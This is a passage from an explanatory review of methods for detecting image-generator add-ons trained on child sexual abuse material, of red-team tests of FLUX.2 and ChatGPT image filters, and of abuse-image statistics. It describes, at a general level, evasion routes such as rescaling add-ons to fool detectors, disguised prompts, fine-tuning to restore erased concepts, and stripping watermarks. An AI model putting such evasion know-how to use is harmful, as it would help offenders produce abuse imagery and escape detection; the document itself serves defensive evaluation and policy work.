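If $H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j)$ stands for the activations at step $t$ from latent $\nu_j$, the average in its simplest form is

$$\Phi(\Delta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j)$$

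The reasoning behind the method is that an add-on makes a fairly small change to the weights, so its effect on the activations should be roughly proportional to that change:

$$H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu) - H^{(t)}(0;\nu) \approx J_t\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is written as one long list of numbers, and the matrix $J_t$ gives the sensitivity of each activation to each weight. Multiplying the two removes weight changes that don't affect the network's calculations and keeps those that do. A classifier that takes the weights directly as input has to treat both kinds of change alike. Experiments are needed to show whether the remaining differences are large enough to separate harmful add-ons from harmless ones.

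The method makes no picture, but it does carry out denoising. If it runs to the last step, the computer briefly holds a latent that a decoder could turn into an image. A site would need legal advice on whether discarding that latent is enough. Other researchers optimise the inputs to make a classifier more accurate, but Suriyakumar and colleagues kept theirs random, because optimised inputs might generate CSAM and searching for them might count as intent.

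### Testing the method on adult content

Suriyakumar and colleagues first tried to separate add-ons trained on pornography from add-ons trained on ordinary pictures. They trained 1,000 of each and varied the training settings so that these wouldn't reveal which kind an add-on was. They ran the tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, its larger successor SDXL, and FLUX.1-dev. For comparison, they trained classifiers on random projections, which compress the weights of each layer into 256 numbers.

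The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful add-on a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Both approaches did very well when the classifier's training data included add-ons trained on the same datasets. When the researchers held back one dataset of each kind for the test, the compressed weights generalised better on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, and Gaussian probing did better on SDXL.

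The researchers argue that the classifier using the weights did best for the wrong reason, because it picked up traces of the dataset as well as its subject. It could tell apart two pornographic datasets, or two ordinary ones. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, Gaussian probing was close to chance on such pairs and accurate only when one dataset was pornographic and the other ordinary. But this doesn't fully explain the result, because the weights did best on unfamiliar datasets, where a classifier that merely recognised familiar ones should do badly. The weights may simply contain more information about both the dataset and the subject.

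Better evidence comes from 1,118 SDXL add-ons made by other people, which the researchers collected from CivitAI, though their counts for the two classes, 493 ordinary and 525 adult, total only 1,018. Creators of adult add-ons had typically used stronger training settings, with a median LoRA rank (the shared inner dimension of its matrices) of 64, compared with 32 for ordinary add-ons. A classifier given only the size of the change in each layer did about as well as one given the compressed weights, so the second classifier had probably learned to associate large changes with adult content.

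Someone could hide that sign by rescaling the add-on. The researchers simulated this by setting the size of every layer's change to 1, then tested classifiers trained on unaltered add-ons:

| Classifier | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed weights | 0.920 | 0.832 |
| Gaussian probing | 0.924 | 0.943 |

The drop for the compressed weights is uncertain because the interval around 0.832, plus or minus 0.095, reaches the original score. Suriyakumar and colleagues also state that rescaling preserves what the add-on does, but this isn't guaranteed. Dividing a layer's change by its size alters how strongly the add-on acts in that layer, by an amount that depends on the size. Evasion succeeds only if the rescaled add-on still produces the content, which a tester could check for adult content by generating images.

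### Testing it on real abuse add-ons

The researchers then tested add-ons specialised for CSAM. Authorised organisations held these add-ons, and the researchers never possessed them or handled any CSAM. About 1,000 add-ons from CivitAI served as the ordinary and adult examples.

| Generator | CSAM add-ons | Random latents for each | Detected | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 512 | all | 82% to 100% |
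| SDXL | 34 | 512 | all | 90% to 100% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 4 | all | 95% to 100% |

The compressed weights did much worse at separating CSAM add-ons from the others, with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.87. They give the classifier hundreds of numbers for every layer, far too many to learn from with so few examples.

Gaussian probing's perfect detection rates are impressive, but they come from small samples. After 18 correct detections out of 18, the true rate could still be as low as 82%, and the confidence intervals assume that the add-ons are independent. Several may have come from one creator or one set of pictures, which would make them easier to recognise as a group. Outsiders can't check this because the researchers withhold the add-ons' origin to avoid helping offenders. The harmful and harmless examples also came from different sources, and a classifier can exploit any systematic difference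 between them. Suriyakumar and colleagues present the results as evidence that the two groups can be separated under their test conditions, not as near-perfect detection in real use.

CSAM add-ons differ from adult ones in the age of the people shown, and from ordinary ones in their sexual content. Testing the classifier on add-ons trained on innocent family photographs, which contain children but no abuse, would also help to reveal what it had learned. If it flagged many of those, it would be detecting children more than abuse, and it could wrongly flag parents who train add-ons to make picture books.

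Even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct alerts when few add-ons are specialised for CSAM. The classifier mistook fewer than 1% of ordinary add-ons for CSAM on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and 4.21% on FLUX. Suppose a site receives 200,000 add-ons in a month, 20 of them specialised for CSAM. A classifier that finds all 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces about 2,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in a hundred is correct. Reviewers can't settle the doubtful cases by generating images, which the method was meant to avoid.

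About 2% to 4% of the adult add-ons also triggered alerts. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that some of these were trained partly on CSAM. If so, the true error rate is lower than the published one, but confirming this would require the training images or an authorised investigation. Alerts are therefore better for deciding which uploads people should examine first than for deleting files automatically.

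The method may also need adjusting for each new generator. On the larger models, it worked well only after the researchers chose several layers and combined them. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, they also had to probe the text encoder, because some add-ons change only that part.

Rescaling is the only evasion they report testing. Later findings may be slow to appear because they ask anyone who discovers a weakness to tell them privately and to publish only after every organisation using the method has installed a fix. That is sensible for a tool meant to combat child abuse, but a lack of published evasions will be weak evidence that none exist.

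### Reading the weights directly

A second method doesn't run the generator at all. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, developed it at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI systems. It relies on singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts, ordered from strongest to weakest. For the change $\Delta W$ that an add-on makes to one weight matrix, this gives

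$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^T + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^T + \dots \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

In the first part, $v_1$ is the input direction the add-on responds to most strongly, $u_1$ is the direction it pushes the layer's output, and $\sigma_1$ is the strength of the push. The method keeps only $u_1$, as a fingerprint of the strongest change the add-on has learned. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, this reduces a million numbers to 1,000.

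Africa and colleagues used the age of the people in the training pictures as a harmless proxy for CSAM. They report that $u_1$ shows what an add-on was trained on, works across different base models, and does not classify unrelated harmless content. It also still worked when they added noise to the weights, rescaled them or stored them with less precision.

The detector resists rescaling because multiplying $\Delta W$ by a positive number multiplies every $\sigma$ by that number and leaves $u_1$ unchanged. The weakness that Suriyakumar and colleagues found therefore affects classifiers that depend on the size of the changes, not every method that reads weights. The detector's resistance to noise and lower precision is more informative, because both can alter $u_1$. All three are still general disturbances, and an opponent who had studied the detector would be a harder test.

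Reading the weights takes less computation than Gaussian probing and avoids the question of what a half-finished latent might count as in law. The evidence for Gaussian probing is more relevant, because its developers tested it on real CSAM add-ons. Age is a reasonable proxy for testing whether weights reveal the subject of the training pictures, but it can't show whether a detector separates abuse from innocent pictures of children, because the children are the same age in both. Testing both methods on the same add-ons would show whether running the generator improves detection, though only an organisation that may lawfully hold the abuse add-ons could do the most important part of that comparison.

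### Detecting an adapted model is not a test of its safeguards

Both audits look for harm that someone has already built into an add-on. They don't measure how easily an attacker could adapt a protected model. A developer could erase a concept, audit the model and find nothing wrong, even if a few minutes of fine-tuning would restore the concept. An audit might catch the resulting add-on once somebody uploaded it, but the earlier audit of the protected model would not have revealed the weakness.

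An audit also doesn't change $t_1$, the time an attacker needs to alter the model. It can make the finished add-on harder to distribute only on sites that agree to screen uploads, but LoRA files are small and easy to exchange privately. The audits cover only add-ons trained directly on harmful pictures, so they can miss harm that arises when a user combines several add-ons or merges models.

Extending the approach to whole generators would be difficult. The classifier learns from hundreds of labelled add-ons for a single base model, but there are few base models, and each has a different internal structure. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether this can be done.

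Researchers could lawfully test whether internal measurements indicate resistance to fine-tuning. They could fine-tune several protected models on adult nudity or another legal concept and record both the activations and the images during training. If the activations showed the concept returning at the same point as the images did, in models and concepts not used to train the classifier, they could replace images in a test of $t_1$. Applying that test to CSAM would still require training on illegal images, which only a tester with legal authority could do.

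## What developers' reports and observed misuse show

Black Forest Labs, the German company that develops FLUX, hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test its five FLUX.2 open-weight models before release. Cinder tried to make them produce potential CSAM and non-consensual intimate images, which show an identifiable person undressed without their agreement. Black Forest Labs published the results in a blog post, *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), and in the model card for the largest model, *FLUX.2-dev*. The company doesn't explain in either document how Cinder dealt with the legal limits on generating such images.

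### How Cinder tested FLUX.2

FLUX.2 has two safety measures in its weights. Black Forest Labs first filtered pornography, other nudity and known CSAM out of the training data. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which the company joined in March 2025 (IWF, 2025), helped it filter out the CSAM. The company then fine-tuned the models several times to suppress certain concepts.

Cinder tested early, intermediate and final checkpoints. The largest model, FLUX.2 [dev], has 32 billion weights. The four [klein] models have between 4 and 9 billion, and Black Forest Labs made them by distillation, which trains a smaller or faster model to imitate a larger one. Distillation is a form of retraining and could weaken a safety measure, so it was sensible to test the models afterwards.

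The attacks used text alone or text with one or more uploaded pictures. Some prompts asked for the image directly, while others disguised the request or built it from individually harmless details. Attacks with uploads asked the model to alter a person in a picture or to combine several people. Human labellers judged the results and noted how a model had avoided a request, for example by cropping the picture. The company used these notes to plan more fine-tuning.

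| Published result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Prompts in the comparison of all models | about 3,800 |
| Prompts in the final test of FLUX.2 [dev], including rival models | about 2,800 |
| Fall in vulnerabilities between earlier and final checkpoints | 77% to 98% |
| Vulnerabilities compared with other popular open models | more than 10 times fewer |

All the results are relative. Black Forest Labs' chart shows each model's rate as a fraction of the rate for Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, the most vulnerable model tested, and gives no absolute rates. If an early checkpoint had produced a prohibited image in half of all attempts, a 77% reduction would leave a rate of 11.5%, and an attacker would need 25 attempts for a 95% chance of success. A 98% reduction would leave a rate of 1%, and the attacker would need 299 attempts for the same chance. If the starting rate were lower, the attacker would need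 more attempts in both cases.

The company also doesn't say how many prompts each model received. If the 3,800 prompts were split equally among ten models, each would have received about 95 per combination of abuse type and input type. A model that never failed in 95 attempts could still have a true failure rate of up to 3.9%.

The comparison probably favours FLUX.2 somewhat. According to the model card, Black Forest Labs used the outside testers' feedback for further safety fine-tuning, so its models, unlike the rival models, had been trained against this kind of attack. The company doesn't say whether the final test used new prompts. As with adversarially trained erasure, a model may do worse against attacks its developer didn't anticipate.

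### No published test of retrained weights

Neither document reports a test of FLUX.2 after adversarial fine-tuning. In the post, Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the evaluation could not directly measure robustness to fine-tuning or LoRAs. The post mentions testing the models before, during and after fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning was the company's own safety training. All the attacks the post lists need only black-box access, although anyone who downloads the models has white-box access.

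Black Forest Labs expects its safety measures to be harder to remove than those of other models, because an attacker would need more skill, data and computing power. It gives no experimental evidence for this. The five-minute attack on FLUX.1-dev by Tae and colleagues needs the original model's weights, and Black Forest Labs has released only protected versions of FLUX.2. An attacker would therefore have to use a method such as DreamBooth, and the published tests don't show how long that would take.

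Black Forest Labs also reports no test of whether ordinary fine-tuning weakens the safety measures in FLUX.2 [dev], for which Hugging Face lists 65 add-ons and 26 fine-tuned versions. In October 2026 the company released a newer open model, described in *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), with one version built specifically for fine-tuning. The company says this model also went through internal misuse tests and an independent safety evaluation, according to kv.by's Russian-language article *Немецкая компания Black Forest Labs представила ИИ-модель FLUX 3 Image Klein*, which gives no results.

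Black Forest Labs says standard moderation can remove nearly all of the remaining vulnerabilities. That claim applies to businesses that run FLUX.2 responsibly. The licence for FLUX.2 [dev] requires filters or manual review, and the company may check known users at random. However, an offender working on a private computer can ignore the licence. The two smallest models have an Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't require filters.

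### OpenAI's test of a hosted service

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) covers two hosted models, Sunburst and Flare, together with their filters. One check can refuse a request before it reaches the image generator. A second system then examines the text and any uploaded images, and later the finished image.

OpenAI ran prompts designed to produce prohibited images and automatically sorted the outcomes into three categories: "safe generated" (the prompt led to an acceptable image), "unsafe generation blocked" (the filters stopped the attempt and the user saw nothing), and "unsafe generation presented" (the user saw a prohibited image).

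If $b$ is the blocked share and $u$ the share that got through, the filters stopped this fraction of the unsafe attempts:

$$F = \frac{b}{b+u}$$

The last column of the table is calculated with this formula.

| System and test | Safe | Blocked | Got through | Unsafe attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunburst, all prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95.3% |
| Flare, all prompts | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% | 93.2% |
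| Images 2.0, all prompts | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% | 93.4% |
| Sunburst, sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99.4% |
| Sunburst, wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78.1% |

Sunburst's filters therefore stopped about 95% of unsafe attempts, but this may overstate the share of unsafe images they stopped. The blocked attempts include requests refused before an image was generated, and some of those might have produced harmless ones. If half of the blocked attempts would have been harmless, the share falls to 91%. If instead one in a hundred of the images automatically labeled "safe" was actually unsafe, the share falls to 92%.

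The differences between the new and old systems are also uncertain. OpenAI compared the results prompt by prompt and found no statistically significant change in how often unsafe images got through, either overall or in any category. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, which would mean one unsafe image from Sunburst and four from Images 2.0. Both new models scored 0.00% for extremism, but those figures are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, so the true rate could be as high as 9%.

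### Why the 95% doesn't apply to open weights

An open model has to be judged without its filters, but the published results show almost nothing about what Sunburst would generate without them. The filters blocked about 172 of the 193 attempts at sexual content. Without filters, those 193 attempts could have produced anywhere from one to 173 prohibited images.

OpenAI's card also reports no attack that changes the model's weights, though an ordinary ChatGPT user could not change them anyway. A hosted service may let through very few unsafe images even if a few minutes of retraining would restore a suppressed concept in its generator.

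Readers also cannot compare OpenAI's 1.09% with Cinder's results for FLUX.2, because the two tests used different prompts and judges, and OpenAI's covered many more subjects, including hate, self-harm and politics. A fair comparison would require sending the same prompts to ChatGPT and to Black Forest Labs' own hosted service, with both companies' filters on. The open models would still need a separate test of their weights.

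### The case for comparison with rival models

Black Forest Labs had Cinder run the same tests on other firms' open models to estimate marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that open-weight models should be judged by marginal risk. The reasoning is that withholding a model protects few people if an offender can easily download another that is just as useful.

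According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with what is already available. Cinder's tests do, so a developer can learn more from them about the effect of a release than from a score for FLUX.2 alone. A tenfold gap matters to someone who only types prompts or uploads pictures.

The gap may not exist for someone who retrains the models. If FLUX.2 and its rivals all produced the concept equally often after an hour of fine-tuning, FLUX.2's better image quality could make it the more useful model for an offender. To estimate marginal risk for this attacker, testers would have to fine-tune all the models with the same effort and compare them again. The 2026 framework makes a related point about language models, that comparing them at release doesn't settle how much harm later fine-tuning could cause.

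### The objection that the baseline rises

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that total risk could grow quickly if every developer uses existing models as the baseline. Suppose the most permissive open model produces a prohibited image in 5% of attempts, and each new release may do so up to a fifth more often than the most permissive one before it. If every release reaches that limit, the rate is 31% after ten releases, although no single step looked large. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, citing Alaga and Chen, and adds that developers don't agree on which baseline to use.

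The choice of baseline can also affect how developers behave. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) discusses whether a company's baseline should include the models it expects competitors to release. If it does, each company can excuse a reckless release by predicting that others will be reckless too. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's framework formally allows marginal risk relative to competitors to justify deployment, and the review lowered the company's score for this.

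Black Forest Labs doesn't appear to have used the comparison to excuse a weaker safeguard, since it reports that its models were much safer than the others. But it is easy to do better than a bad rival. If the worst model failed in 80% of attempts, a model with a tenth of that failure rate would still fail in 8%, and an attacker would need only 36 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. For a similar reason, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating an increase in risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

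A fixed limit would stop the drift. In the example of ten releases, a limit of 10% would have blocked the fourth. But a fixed limit can also block a model that adds almost nothing to current risk because a worse one is already public. Blocking such a model is easier to justify for open weights than for a hosted service, because a developer can shut down a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can recall every copy of released weights. A bad release also becomes part of the next developer's baseline.

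Developers could use both standards. The comparison would show what a release adds today, and the fixed limit would apply regardless of what other companies had released. For the fixed limit, Black Forest Labs would need to publish the absolute rates behind its chart.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

Unlike developers' testers, who study images they produced themselves, the IWF's analysts assess images that offenders have made and shared. In the first half of 2026, they confirmed that 6,310 photorealistic AI-generated images met the legal definition of CSAM, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The total for all of 2025 was just over 4,500, so the monthly average nearly tripled. These figures cover only still images.

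British analysts grade these images from A, the most severe category, to C. Metro's *AI-kinderporno wordt een steeds groter probleem* (2026), a Dutch news report, gives 350 images in category A and 403 in category B for the first half of 2026. The other 88% were in category C, up from 62% in 2025. Categories A and B together had 753 images in that half-year, compared with roughly 1,700 in all of 2025, so the growth was in category C. For still images, these figures don't support Metro's description of the material as increasingly severe.

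Videos may follow a different pattern. Euronews' *Infinite violations AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery report finds* (2026), which covers an earlier IWF report, reports that more than 65% of over 3,400 AI-generated videos were in category A. The half-year count therefore can't show whether AI-generated abuse material as a whole became more or less severe.

Reports from children also suggest that misuse is growing. In the first half of 2026, the Report Remove service received 420 reports from under-18s who believed that someone had faked or manipulated a sexual image of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The figures include other kinds of image editing, so AI may not have been involved in every case, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026).

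### Why a count can't identify the safeguard that failed

The IWF's figures leave no doubt that people use image generators to make CSAM, but a count of images doesn't reveal how they made them. An offender could have produced the same picture in several ways:

- with an old open model that never had an effective safety measure
- with a protected model and a LoRA that restored the suppressed concept
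- with an open model whose filter the offender had switched off
- through a hosted service whose filters missed the image.

Each route would call for a different response. Better filters on hosted services wouldn't affect a retrained open model, and more durable erasure in new models wouldn't affect old ones that people have already downloaded. The IWF has used its figures to support calls for binding legislation requiring companies to develop safer models. The count is a good reason to act, but lawmakers can't use it to determine which safety measure to require.

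The IWF's figures also can't be turned into an attack success rate, because nobody knows how many images offenders tried to make or how many attempts a safety measure stopped. One person with a suitable model could produce thousands of images in a few days. A rise in the total may therefore mean more offenders, more images from each offender, or more images found by analysts.

The analysts also have to recognise that an image came from AI. According to Euronews, they rely on visible mistakes, a victim's statement or information from the creator. They also used to mention an overly polished look, but an analyst says in IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* that this sign stopped being reliable in 2025. As generators improve, analysts may mistake more AI images for photographs, and the count could fall while misuse grows.

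Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* warns that a company may find more harmful outputs in its own tests only because it tested more or got better at detecting them.

Marks in an image can sometimes help identify its source. OpenAI adds signed metadata and an invisible watermark to images from ChatGPT. If an abuse image carried both, investigators would have good evidence that it came from OpenAI's service and that the filters had missed it. A missing mark proves much less, because people can strip metadata from a file, and anyone who runs FLUX.2 on their own computer can leave out the watermarking code that comes with it.

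Files on a seized computer could be more informative, especially if they included the model, any add-ons, the prompts and the settings. Investigators could then see whether the offender had retrained the model or turned off its filter. An authorised tester could also repeat the generation with each safety measure on and off to find out which one had failed.
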